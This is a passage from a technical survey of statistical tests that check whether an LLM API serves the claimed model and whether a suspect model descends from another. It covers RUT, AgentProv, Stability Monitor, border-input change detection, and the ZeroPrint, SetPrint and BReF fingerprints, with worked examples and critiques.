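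They summarise the results by the area under this power curve. They also call this area an AUC, but it is different from the AUC used to score fingerprints. A test would get an area of 0.9 if it never detected the jailbreak when it was used in less than 10% of requests and always detected it above that level. Across all six combinations of model and jailbreak, RUT's area was between 0.86 and 0.90, and that of the MMD test from MET was between 0.75 and 0.82.

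This comparison somewhat disadvantages MET. Each test could send 100 requests to the suspect, and MET's MMD test used them to get ten answers to each of ten prompts, less than half the sample that Gao and colleagues used. RUT also had 10,000 reference answers. A third test used the same log-rank scores as RUT but pooled them across prompts without converting them to percentiles, and its area was at most 0.02 below RUT's. So for jailbreaks, most of RUT's advantage seems to come from the reference model's probabilities and the wider spread of prompts. The percentiles matter more for subtle changes such as quantization, where the pooled version did far worse.

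The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. RUT doesn't depend on special wording or repetition, so an auditor can use new prompts of this kind for every audit. A provider then can't identify them by looking for known test questions or duplicates. Using each prompt only once also makes it less likely that the provider will return a stored answer.

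A provider might still notice a customer who always sets the temperature to 0.5 and limits answers to 30 tokens, as Zhu and colleagues did. They didn't test RUT against a provider who knows how it works. They suggest that such a provider could use the genuine model only for prompts on which the substitute's scores would look unusual.

The MMD test compares characters, so a small formatting change can trigger it. RUT avoids this problem. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's own service, the MMD test found a difference in every trial, while RUT found one in 19% of them. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one place. Once they put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

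However, RUT needs the reference model's token probabilities, so it can check a company that serves Llama but not one that resells Claude. It may also lose power when the auditor allows for ordinary differences between honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that adapted versions of RUT and MET, calibrated to tolerate such differences, had no power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

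### Tool choices instead of text

Many applications let a language model act through tools, which are functions such as "create a calendar event" that the developer describes in the request. The model responds with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Some serving systems return only this tool call, so a text-based test has little to compare. A provider's hidden system prompt can also change a model's wording without changing which tool it picks.

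AgentProv, by Wang and colleagues, therefore compares tool choices. The suspect endpoint must support tool calls, but the auditor doesn't need any model's weights or probabilities, so the test also works on closed models.

The test uses 20 templates, each with a request and several tools that could all fulfil it. In one template, the request is to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm, and the tools are `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` and `book_calendar_event`, all with identical descriptions. In another, the request is to email a short greeting, and the tools are Gmail, Outlook and a generic mail tool. The auditor sends each template 50 times and shuffles the tools each time, so that a tendency to pick the first one doesn't distort the result. Replies with no tool call and replies with a malformed one count as separate outcomes.

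To compare the choices, AgentProv uses MMD with the one-hot kernel, applied to the outcomes within each template. For one template, let p_a be the share of reference responses that choose option a, and q_a the share of suspect responses. Two random reference responses match with probability Σp_a², two suspect responses with probability Σq_a², and one of each with probability Σp_a q_a. The MMD is therefore:

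$$\sum_a p_a^2+\sum_a q_a^2-2\sum_a p_a q_a=\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

Suppose the reference picks `create_event` 40 times out of 50 and `schedule_meeting` 10 times, while the suspect picks them 25 and 20 times and `add_event` 5 times. The shares differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. With K templates, each supplies 1/K of the responses, and the overall statistic is:

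$$T=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a (p_{k,a}-q_{k,a})^2$$

This kernel had almost no power on long texts. But a template usually has only four to six possible outcomes, so matches are common. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often a model chooses each outcome.

Unlike MET's estimate, T includes each response's match with itself. This biases T, but the bias is the same in the shuffled samples, so the permutation test accounts for it. The auditor shuffles labels only within each template, because choices of calendar tool aren't interchangeable with choices of email tool.

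### What the 630 pairs show

Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, which form 630 pairs. AgentProv, MET and RUT each rejected equality for all 630. When each model was compared with a second sample from itself, AgentProv and MET made no false rejections and RUT made two. A threshold of 0.05 should produce about 1.8 false rejections in 36 tests, so RUT's two aren't evidence against it. A test with a false-positive rate of exactly 5% would make no false rejections in 36 comparisons about 16% of the time.

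So AgentProv can tell these models apart, but the experiment was too easy to show which test is best. It does allow a rough comparison of how many requests the tests use. AgentProv sent 1,000 requests to each suspect and MET sent 1,250, while RUT needed only 100, plus 10,000 answers from the local reference. When Wang and colleagues limited AgentProv to 100 requests, it separated 91.9% of the pairs with ten templates and ten samples each, but only 65.6% when the requests were spread over 20 templates. With 500 requests and ten templates, it separated all but one pair (99.84%).

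AgentProv's more useful result may be on closed models, which RUT can't test without their token probabilities. When AgentProv compared nine OpenAI models with themselves through OpenAI's official endpoint, it accepted all nine, and it rejected all 36 pairs of different models. It also accepted all nine when the suspect was the same model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers.

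AgentProv still separated all 66 pairs in a smaller set of 12 models when Wang and colleagues replaced every tool name with a random neutral string. This result casts doubt on their claim that real tool names are essential, and on their explanation that the test works because models acquire preferences among real tools during training. Familiarity with particular tool names can't be the whole reason the models choose differently.

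They also tried to make one model imitate another. They gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt describing GPT-4o's tool choices, with examples, but the test still distinguished it from GPT-4o, and the measured distance between the two models was larger than without the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better. A 1.5B Qwen model trained on a 7B Qwen model's choices in 48 templates passed the test on those templates, but failed on 12 it hadn't seen (p = 0.013). An auditor should therefore keep some templates private.

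Keeping the templates private won't help if the provider can recognise the general pattern. Few customers offer a model four equivalent calendar tools with matching descriptions and send the same request 50 times, although Wang and colleagues describe the templates as ordinary tool-use tasks. RUT's queries seem harder to recognise.

A simpler test of the same kind doesn't need tool support. Miao had models pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compared how often they gave each answer. For four models, the study estimated that an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, not counting the stored reference answers.

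### Evidence that builds up over time

An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour with a false-positive rate of 5% should expect about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would prevent most of them, but the test would then miss small changes, however long they lasted. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that combines evidence from many checks.

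The system sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, for a total of 800 short requests per check. A separate model converts every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. Slightly different wording therefore doesn't count as a complete mismatch. For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between the earlier responses x and the new responses y:

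$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

This is the MMD formula with the similarity of two points defined as the negative of the distance between them. The system sums the results over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

The earlier responses come from a baseline check of the same endpoint, so Stability Monitor can't show whether the endpoint was running the right model to begin with.

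To combine the p-values, the system uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that measures evidence against the null hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. One standard way to get an e-value from a p-value is:

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.04 gives an e-value of 2.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. If the checks are independent, the auditor can multiply their e-values. Three checks with p = 0.04 give a product of 15.6, and a fourth raises it to 39. Checks with e-values below 1 lower the product.

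If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold even if the auditor doesn't decide in advance when to stop. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same threshold in a method for catching wrong answers while a model is still producing them.

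It isn't clear that Stability Monitor has this guarantee. Leshin and colleagues don't state which formula they use to combine the p-values or where they set the threshold. Their checks also share a baseline, so they aren't independent. If the baseline sample is unusual, every later check will tend to indicate a change, and multiplying the results would exaggerate the evidence.

In a controlled test of Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server, checked it every hour, and changed one thing after the first few checks. The tool detected four kinds of change at the next check: a different model family (Qwen to Llama), a newer version of a small Qwen model, different software for running the model, and 8-bit quantization of a 14B Qwen model. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change produced exactly one alarm,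 which is encouraging, but the paper gives no false-positive rate from a long run without changes.

A change on a live endpoint can be hard to distinguish from constant instability. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, which makes the model, raised none. In December, Stability Monitor detected a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show that Parasail had replaced the model.

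### Cheaper checks with a single token

Both tests by Timothée Chauvin and his co-authors also compare an endpoint with its own past, but they need only the first token of each response. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them for each token over several requests. It then takes the average absolute difference between the old and new values and runs a permutation test.

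Chauvin's team built a benchmark from five small open models, with 58 altered versions of each, some fine-tuned on a single example. The log-probability method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MET. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the team could reach returned log-probabilities. Providers can also obstruct the method, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

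The team tracked 189 live endpoints and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, a rate of a little under one per endpoint per year. It could not confirm these changes with the providers. Of the four it contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without log-probabilities by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and a small change to the model moves them 0.002 apart. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.05%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises from 50% to 88%. For most other prompts, low temperature hides the change, because one token is clearly ahead and the model picks it every time, both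 before and after the change.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first output token varies. This search found at least one border input at 78% of 131 endpoints. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to set a baseline, and for later checks sends five border inputs three times each.

The team averaged the differences in token frequencies across prompts and, on live endpoints, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token from the baseline is missing from the new sample, would cause too many false alarms with only three samples. When two tokens are perfectly tied, all three samples give the same token 25% of the time, so over five such prompts the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%.

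On a larger version of the benchmark, hourly checks with border inputs had an AUC of 0.9 and would cost $2.20 a year. MET did surprisingly well at temperature 0, with an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year. At temperature 1 in the earlier benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.670 at $146 a year, although the two benchmarks did not use all the same models. Temperature 0 removes the sampling noise that can hide a very small change.

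Border inputs are specific to a model, so an auditor may have to search for new ones after each change, whereas Stability Monitor can keep using the same prompts. The border-input method also requires access to the first token the model produces. At two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock, the models reasoned before answering and the service hid the reasoning, so the team couldn't use the method there.

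## Fingerprints from how a model's text changes when the prompt changes

Equality tests are too sensitive for an owner who wants to recognise fine-tuned copies of a model. The owner needs a measurement that fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged. One candidate is the way a model's answers change after a small edit to the prompt.

Suppose a company fine-tunes someone else's model to write formally and end every answer with a disclaimer. Almost every answer changes, so the two models' answers may no longer look alike. But if the new training moves all answers in about the same direction, that shift cancels out when we compare one model's answers to two versions of a prompt. Let f(x) be the average embedding of the original model's answers to prompt x. If the copy's average is g(x) = f(x) + c, with the same shift c for every prompt, then for an edited prompt x′:

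$$g(x')-g(x)=f(x')-f(x)$$

If fine-tuning shifted every answer equally, the copy would react to a change in the prompt exactly as the original does, even if none of their answers matched. Real fine-tuning shifts answers unequally, so the method's success depends on how close to equal the shifts are.

Reactions to prompt changes may also separate unrelated models better than answers do. Independently developed models often give similar answers to the same question, so *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats similar answers as weak evidence of descent. An odd reaction to a harmless edit is less likely to come from knowledge the models share. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) add in *Beyond QA Matching* that later training may change a model's preferred answer without removing its characteristic reactions. Their fingerprint, BReF, measures those reactions in answer probabilities, while the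 methods below use text.

### Origins in image classifiers

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary separates the pictures that get one label from those that get another. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) fingerprints a classifier with artificial images near this boundary. The owner records the classifier's labels for these images, sends the same images to a suspect classifier, and counts how many labels match.

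Any good classifier gives the same label to an image far from the boundary, so a match there isn't evidence of copying. If an image is exactly on the boundary, compressing or retraining the classifier can flip its label, so a copy might not match. Cao and colleagues therefore searched for images a short distance from the boundary. For a classifier of ImageNet photographs, finding one took about 76 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for an existing attack that gave comparable fingerprints.

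IPGuard compares labels, so it can't be used when the copy has different ones, for example because someone retrained an animal classifier to sort medical images. ModelDiff, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), instead compares how much each model's output changes when an image is altered. It gives both models the same ordinary images, along with versions containing noise designed to change the original model's output. For each image, it measures the distance between a model's outputs for the two versions. This produces one list of distances per model. The lists have the same length whatever the labels are, so ModelDiff can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. It gave the correct result for 91.7% of 144 pairs of models in which one was built from the other.

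Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's label for almost any image. The owner computes this pattern v from its own model, then records the suspect's outputs for n images with and without it:

$$[\,f(x_1),\ f(x_1+v),\ \dots,\ f(x_n),\ f(x_n+v)\,]$$

A classifier trained on the owner's outputs tends to inherit the weakness that the pattern exploits, while one trained independently on the same data is less likely to have it. Peng and colleagues confirmed this by computing such patterns for many models that classify images of clothing. The copies' patterns differed from the owner's about a third as much as the independent models' patterns did.

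All three methods use the owner's model to find inputs where a small change has a large effect. This is harder with a language model because nobody can add faint noise to a word, and the output is open-ended text instead of a label.

### How ZeroPrint works

ZeroPrint, the method proposed in *Reading Between the Lines*, replaces the faint noise with word substitutions and the labels with embeddings. It needs only text from both the source model and the suspect. With its default settings, it works as follows:

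1. Take two programming problems from HumanEval, cut each to its first 20 words, and put "Complete the following code:" in front. Models that have had no training in following instructions can also handle such prompts.
2. Make four variants of each prompt. In each variant, replace three random words with words that a standard table of word embeddings lists among their ten nearest neighbours.
3. Send each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, for 200 responses in total.
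4. Convert every prompt and response into a 768-number embedding with a separate encoder, and average the 20 response embeddings for each prompt.
5. Subtract the embedding of each original prompt from those of its variants to get the input differences Δx. Do the same with the average response embeddings to get the output differences Δy.

The substitutions are meant to preserve the meaning but often change it. In one example from the paper, "Write a function" becomes "Book a function" and "True" becomes "Fact". A model may respond to such a prompt as it would to one containing a mistake.

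From these differences ZeroPrint estimates a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how strongly each output number responds to each input number. For the original prompt i, it picks the matrix J that minimises:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}\lVert \Delta y_{ij}-J\,\Delta x_{ij}\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert J\rVert_F^2,\qquad \alpha=0.001$$

The first part measures how badly J predicts the four output differences from the input differences. The second part, α times the sum of the squared entries of J, penalises large entries. This method is called ridge regression. It needs the penalty because J has 768 × 768 = 589,824 unknown entries and the four output differences supply only 3,072 numbers. Infinitely many matrices would fit those numbers perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small entries.

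Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the single variant changed the prompt by (1, 0) and the response by (0.5, 0.2). The estimate would be almost exactly:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the observed reaction. The second column is all zeros because no variant changed the prompt's second number, so it doesn't show whether the model would react to such a change.

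ZeroPrint averages the matrices for the two prompts to get the model's fingerprint. It compares fingerprints by Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the entries of two matrices rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the correlation exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the suspect as a descendant of the source.

### The theorem about gradients

ZeroPrint's main theoretical argument is that a gradient contains more information about a model's weights than an output does. It concerns a single unit of a neural network:

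$$Y=f(WX+K),\qquad D=\frac{dY}{dX}=W f'(WX+K)$$

Here X is the input, W is the weight to be learned, K is a known constant, f is a curved function, Y is the output, and D is the gradient. The theorem compares the Fisher information of Y with that of D. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of an observation depends on an unknown quantity, so more of it allows a more precise estimate of that quantity.

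If X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², and f″(K) isn't zero, the theorem states that approximately:

$$I_D(W)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{f'(K)^2}{2W^2 f''(K)^2\sigma^2}+4\right) I_Y(W)$$

So the gradient has more than four times as much information about W as the output. In the proof, WX + K is normal with variance W²σ², so its Fisher information about W is 2/W². Y is a function of WX + K alone, and processing a quantity can't add information about W, so Y has at most 2/W² as well. For the gradient, the proof replaces f′ with a straight line near K. This makes D approximately normal, with mean W f′(K) and variance W⁴f″(K)²σ², and a standard formula then gives its information.

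The theorem covers one weight in one unit, but a language model has billions of weights in many layers. The straight-line approximation also holds only while WX stays small.

The more serious problem is that the theorem treats the input as random and hidden from the observer, but an auditor chooses the prompts and so knows them. If f is the sigmoid, X = 1 and K = 1, weights of 1 and 1.5 give almost the same gradient, about 0.105, but outputs of 0.88 and 0.92. The output here determines the weight exactly, because the sigmoid always rises, while the gradient leaves two possibilities. The factor f′(WX + K) in the gradient also contains W. *Reading Between the Lines* overlooks this when it argues informally that the factor is constant for a fixed input, so that the gradient reveals W directly.

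Centring the inputs on zero also favours the gradient. When X is zero, the output is f(K), which doesn't depend on W, whereas the gradient is W f′(K), which does. If the inputs were centred on some other value μ, the limit on the output's information would rise to:

$$\frac{2}{W^2}+\frac{\mu^2}{W^2\sigma^2}$$

This grows without bound as the inputs become less variable, so the proof no longer gives the gradient a guaranteed advantage.

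Even if the theorem held for whole language models, it would apply to their true gradients, which ZeroPrint doesn't observe. ZeroPrint computes its matrix from the 200 text responses, so by the data-processing inequality, which the proof also uses, the matrix can't contain more information about the weights than those responses do together. The matrix could still work better than the raw responses if it removes sampling noise or habits that fine-tuning changes, but only experiments can show whether it does.

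### What four differences can determine

We can see what the matrix contains by solving the ridge regression. Put the four input differences for one prompt side by side as the columns of a 768 × 4 matrix ΔX, and the output differences in the same way as ΔY. The solution is:

$$J=\Delta Y\,(\Delta X^{\top}\Delta X+\alpha I)^{-1}\,\Delta X^{\top}$$

Every model gets the same prompts, and the same encoder turns them into numbers, so the input differences are identical for all models and only the output differences, ΔY, depend on the model. The regression therefore applies the same transformation to every model's ΔY.

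Every column of J is a weighted sum of the four output differences, so J has rank at most 4, meaning its columns have at most four independent directions. A 768 × 768 matrix can have rank up to 768. The average over two prompts has rank at most 8. Eight output differences of 768 numbers each, or 6,144 numbers in total, determine all 589,824 entries of the fingerprint, so the fingerprint is 96 times as large as the model data used to compute it.

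For a single prompt, the matrix also predicts no change in the output for any edit whose input difference is perpendicular to the four that ZeroPrint tried. The 768-dimensional space has at least 764 independent directions of this kind, so the estimate gives little information about how the model reacts to other edits.

Comparing two such matrices amounts to comparing the models' output differences, with weights that depend on the prompts. If the input differences are perpendicular to one another, the dot product of two models' matrices for one prompt is:

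$$\langle J,J'\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{s_j^2}{(s_j^2+\alpha)^2}\ \Delta y_j\cdot\Delta y'_j$$

Here s_j is the length of the j-th input difference, and Δy′_j is the second model's reaction to the same variant. (Pearson correlation also subtracts each matrix's average entry and divides by its overall size.) A variant that moves the prompt by a squared distance of 0.1 gets a weight of about 10, while one that moves it by a squared distance of 0.01 gets about 83. ZeroPrint thus gives the most weight to the variants that change the prompt least, whose effects may be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

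Ridge regression has a different problem when all the edits are extremely small, because the penalty then outweighs the data. In tests of ways to explain hidden models' predictions, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) found that the fitted function became constant regardless of the model's behaviour. This needn't ruin a ZeroPrint comparison, since correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the entries, but the matrix would be a poor estimate of a gradient.

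### Comparing the changes directly

SetPrint, the method by Han and colleagues, leaves out the Jacobian. It uses four code prompts with four variants each, made by swapping neighbouring letters in five words, and ten samples per prompt. This also comes to 200 responses. SetPrint scales each of the 16 output differences to length 1, so that a few large reactions don't dominate, and calculates:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r'_i-\bar r')$$

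Here r_i and r′_i are the scaled reactions of the source and the suspect to the same edit, and r̄ and r̄′ are each model's average reaction. Subtracting the average removes what all of a model's reactions have in common, such as a tendency to comment on typos.

On LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances made from seven base models, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776. ZeroPrint had 0.721 when Han and colleagues ran it, almost the same as the 0.720 its own paper reports. Averaging the matched dot products without subtracting the averages gave 0.755. So a method can do better than ZeroPrint without estimating a gradient. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Jacobian, because SetPrint also uses different edits and twice as many original prompts.

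Han and colleagues then shuffled the suspect's reactions, so that each was compared with the source's reaction to a different edit. When they shuffled across all 16 edits, the AUC fell to 0.494, no better than guessing, and they conclude that matching the individual edits matters. But when they shuffled only among the four variants of the same prompt, the AUC was still 0.746. Matching the original prompts but not the edits therefore preserves roughly nine tenths of the advantage over guessing.

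This weakens the case that SetPrint identifies models by their reactions to the edits. SetPrint computes all four differences for a prompt by subtracting the same average response, the one to the unedited prompt. If two models respond similarly to that prompt, all their differences will tend to point the same way, even if the edits have no effect. So some of SetPrint's success may come from the models' responses to the original prompt, which the subtraction was meant to remove. Or related models may react alike to any typo in a given prompt. Han and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations.

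### Which settings matter

ZeroPrint's AUC on LeafBench rose from only 0.607 with one response per prompt to 0.720 with 20, then levelled off. Subtracting one average from another makes sampling noise a bigger problem, because the difference contains the noise of both. Suppose single responses typically lie 0.4 from their average in embedding space, and an edit shifts that average by 0.1. With one response per prompt, the noise in the difference is about 0.57, almost six times the size of the shift. With 20 responses, the noise is about 0.13, which is still larger than the shift.

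Using 14 variants per prompt instead of four also helped, raising the AUC to 0.778, but it required 600 responses instead of 200. With only one or two variants, the results were unstable.

Increasing the number of original prompts from one to five made little difference, which is surprising if each new prompt reveals more about the model. Averaging the matrices could be the cause, because it mixes a model's reactions near one prompt with its reactions near another, and these may have little to do with each other. Comparing the matrices prompt by prompt would avoid this.

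The type of prompt mattered more:

| Source of the prompts | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Completing code | 0.720 |
| Wikipedia | Continuing text | 0.698 |
| DROP | Answering questions about a passage | 0.676 |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 0.665 |
| TruthfulQA | Answering general questions | 0.622 |

The ZeroPrint paper attributes the advantage of code to its structure, which leads models to respond more consistently. This seems plausible, given how much noise affects the method. But the paper compared the five sources on the same benchmark it used for the headline score, so picking the best source may have raised that score slightly.

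With different encoders, the AUC was 0.683 for embeddings of 256 numbers, 0.702 for 384, about 0.72 for two encoders with 768, and 0.698 for 1,024. The ZeroPrint team attributes the drop at 1,024 to the larger matrix, which it says is harder to estimate from few queries. That explanation is doubtful, because the matrix is a fixed transformation of the output differences whatever its size. The encoders also differ in their training, and a gap of 0.02 isn't much larger than the standard deviation of 0.013 between repeated runs of ZeroPrint.

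### Disguised models and unrelated ones

A provider who wants to hide a model's origin could have a small model paraphrase each prompt, or add random noise to the logits. The ZeroPrint paper tested both methods on a Qwen and a Llama model and compared each disguised model with the original. The similarity stayed between about 0.87 and 0.91. More noise didn't consistently lower it, so differences of a few hundredths are probably random.

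These scores mean little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. The robustness test doesn't include any, but another experiment in the paper does. In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.943 against a second sample from itself, and between 0.529 and 0.578 against models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. By that standard, the disguised models are still easy to recognise.

However, a disguised copy with the same weights is easier to identify than a fine-tuned descendant. Zeng and colleagues ran ZeroPrint's official code on 34 open models. The average similarity was 0.6325 between a model and its direct parent, and 0.5510 between models from different families. On this scale, 0.5 seems to mean no correlation. The gap is only about 0.08, so a disguise that lowered the score by a few hundredths could remove much of it. Nobody has yet reported this kind of test on a disguised,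 fine-tuned descendant.

The paraphrasing result is also hard to interpret. A paraphraser might well change "Book a function" back to "Write a function", which would undo the edit whose effect ZeroPrint is meant to measure. The ZeroPrint paper argues that the difference between the original and edited prompts survives paraphrasing, but does not measure how much of it survives.

### When the shift doesn't cancel

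A hidden system prompt is a simple way to test whether subtraction removes shared changes, because it leaves the weights the same. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) placed 12 models behind 18 system prompts for services such as a shopping assistant and a medical adviser. ZeroPrint named the right model in 48.1% of cases when its stored fingerprints came from a general system prompt. This is far better than guessing among 27 candidates, but subtraction clearly didn't remove all of the system prompt's effect. With stored fingerprints from the other system prompts, ZeroPrint was right in 78.2% of cases, although some of the improvement may come from having 12 candidates instead of 27.

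A separate problem is that a filter that checks whether a question suits the service flagged ZeroPrint's fixed code prompts as off-topic in 112 of 180 cases. A medical assistant that refuses to complete code gives ZeroPrint little to measure, because it may refuse the original prompt and all the variants in the same words.

Changing the chat template can also hide a relationship. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-trained models with models derived from them. ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.775 when the source was an instruction-trained model, but 0.535, barely better than guessing, when it was the original pretrained model. The pretrained models received plain prompts, while many of their descendants received the same prompts inside a chat template. This mismatch probably explains much of the poor result, since another method that had also failed on this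 benchmark reached an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain prompts.

Some newer methods search for revealing inputs, as the image fingerprints did. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, start with a multiple-choice question and pick an answer that the owner's model is unlikely to give. They then optimise text added to the prompt until the model prefers that answer. Each prompt must meet a minimum margin in log-odds. A margin of 2 means that the chosen answer has a probability of at most 12% before the change and at least 88% after it. The auditor sends the altered prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the chosen answers.

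This method had an average AUC of 0.986 across four model families. Constructing the prompts requires the weights of the owner's model, but testing a suspect model requires only its text output. Wu, Bai and colleagues also found that very strong alterations can make unrelated models switch to the chosen answer. As with IPGuard, the most useful inputs affect more than the original model but not every model.

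Stemma also uses multiple-choice questions, but it changes only the order of the options. It selects questions that the source answers wrongly but confidently, choosing the same option in any order, and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. Unlike IPGuard, it therefore uses questions far from the decision boundary, where fine-tuning is less likely to change the answer. These questions can still reveal descent because a shared mistake is stronger evidence of it than a shared correct answer. Stemma's AUC of 0.967 suggests that, without measuring reactions to edited prompts, an auditor who chooses the questions well can get a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning.

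## Fingerprints from how answer probabilities change when the prompt changes

ZeroPrint and SetPrint estimate a model's average answer from a few random samples, so sampling noise limits both. With BReF, the fingerprint by Zeng and colleagues, the auditor instead asks multiple-choice questions and reads the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters.

Suppose an edit to a question raises the probability of "B" from 15% to 25%. An auditor who can read probabilities can see this with one request for each version, but one who sees only text has to estimate it by counting answers. With 20 answers to each version, as many as ZeroPrint collects, the estimated change would have a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point change.

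### Reading the four letters

Each prompt contains a question and four options, and the auditor reads the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token. Other tokens usually take some of the probability. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) found that the four letters received 79% of the probability in one small Qwen model and 73% in another. BReF divides each letter's probability by the sum of the four, so that the four values add up to 1.

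Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) compared the two on 15 models in *Mind the Gap* and found that the choice could shift accuracy by up to 11% and change which model ranked first. BReF uses the letters without a space for every model to keep the comparison consistent, although that format may be less natural for some models than for others.

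### From 13 edits to one score

Zeng and colleagues took 971 items from four public datasets of sentence pairs, claims and instructions, and added answer options from fixed templates. The score does not depend on which option is correct. Each model gets every question in its original form and with each of 13 fixed edits, which makes 13,594 prompts. Many of the edits change only the format, for example by adding a space at the end, doubling the line breaks or writing "(A)" for "A.". Others reword a phrase, for example by replacing "Which option" with "Choose the option", or add "Please answer carefully."

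For each edit t and option c, BReF records the log-ratio of the new probability to the original one:

$$r_{t,c}=\log\frac{p_t(c)}{p_0(c)}$$

This is positive if the edit makes the option more likely and negative if the edit makes it less likely. Thirteen edits and four options give 52 numbers per question.

Here is one edit and its effect on two models:

| Option | Model 1 | Log-ratio | Model 2 | Log-ratio |
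|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 → 0.60 | −0.154 | 0.40 → 0.35 | −0.134 |
| B | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.511 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 → 0.16 | −0.223 |
| D | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 → 0.09 | −0.105 |

Multiplying the log-ratios option by option and adding the products gives 0.168. The lengths of the two lists (the square roots of their summed squares) are 0.534 and 0.402. The cosine similarity is 0.168 / (0.534 × 0.402), or about 0.78. BReF rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1:

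$$S=\frac{1+\cos}{2}$$

The score for this edit is therefore about 0.89. Both models moved probability from A to B, which makes the score high, but only Model 2 also moved some away from C and D.

The full method compares each pair of models on only 25 of the 971 questions. To choose them, BReF calculates the length of each model's 52-number list for every question and ranks the questions by the geometric mean of the two lengths (the square root of their product). A question ranks high only if both models react to the edits. If one list has length 4 and the other 0.01, for example, the geometric mean is only 0.2, although the ordinary average is about 2. BReF then joins each model's lists for the 25 highest-ranked questions into one list of 1,300 numbers and calculates a single cosine between the two models' lists. Zeng and colleagues describe this as using the size of a reaction to choose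 where to compare two models, and its direction to measure how alike they are.

They tested 34 open models, most with about 7 billion weights. The average score was 0.967 (a cosine of about 0.93) between a model and its direct parent, and 0.532 (a cosine of about 0.06) between models from different families, so unrelated models' reactions had almost nothing in common. This fits an earlier finding in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) that how well a prompt format works for one model is only weakly related to how well it works for another.

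### What the log-ratio cancels

Models also tend to favour certain answer letters whatever the options contain, as *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) showed. Fine-tuning could change this preference. Let z_c be the logit of letter c, and let Δ stand for the change that an edit causes. Then:

$$r_c=\Delta z_c-\Delta\log\sum_{d}e^{z_d}$$

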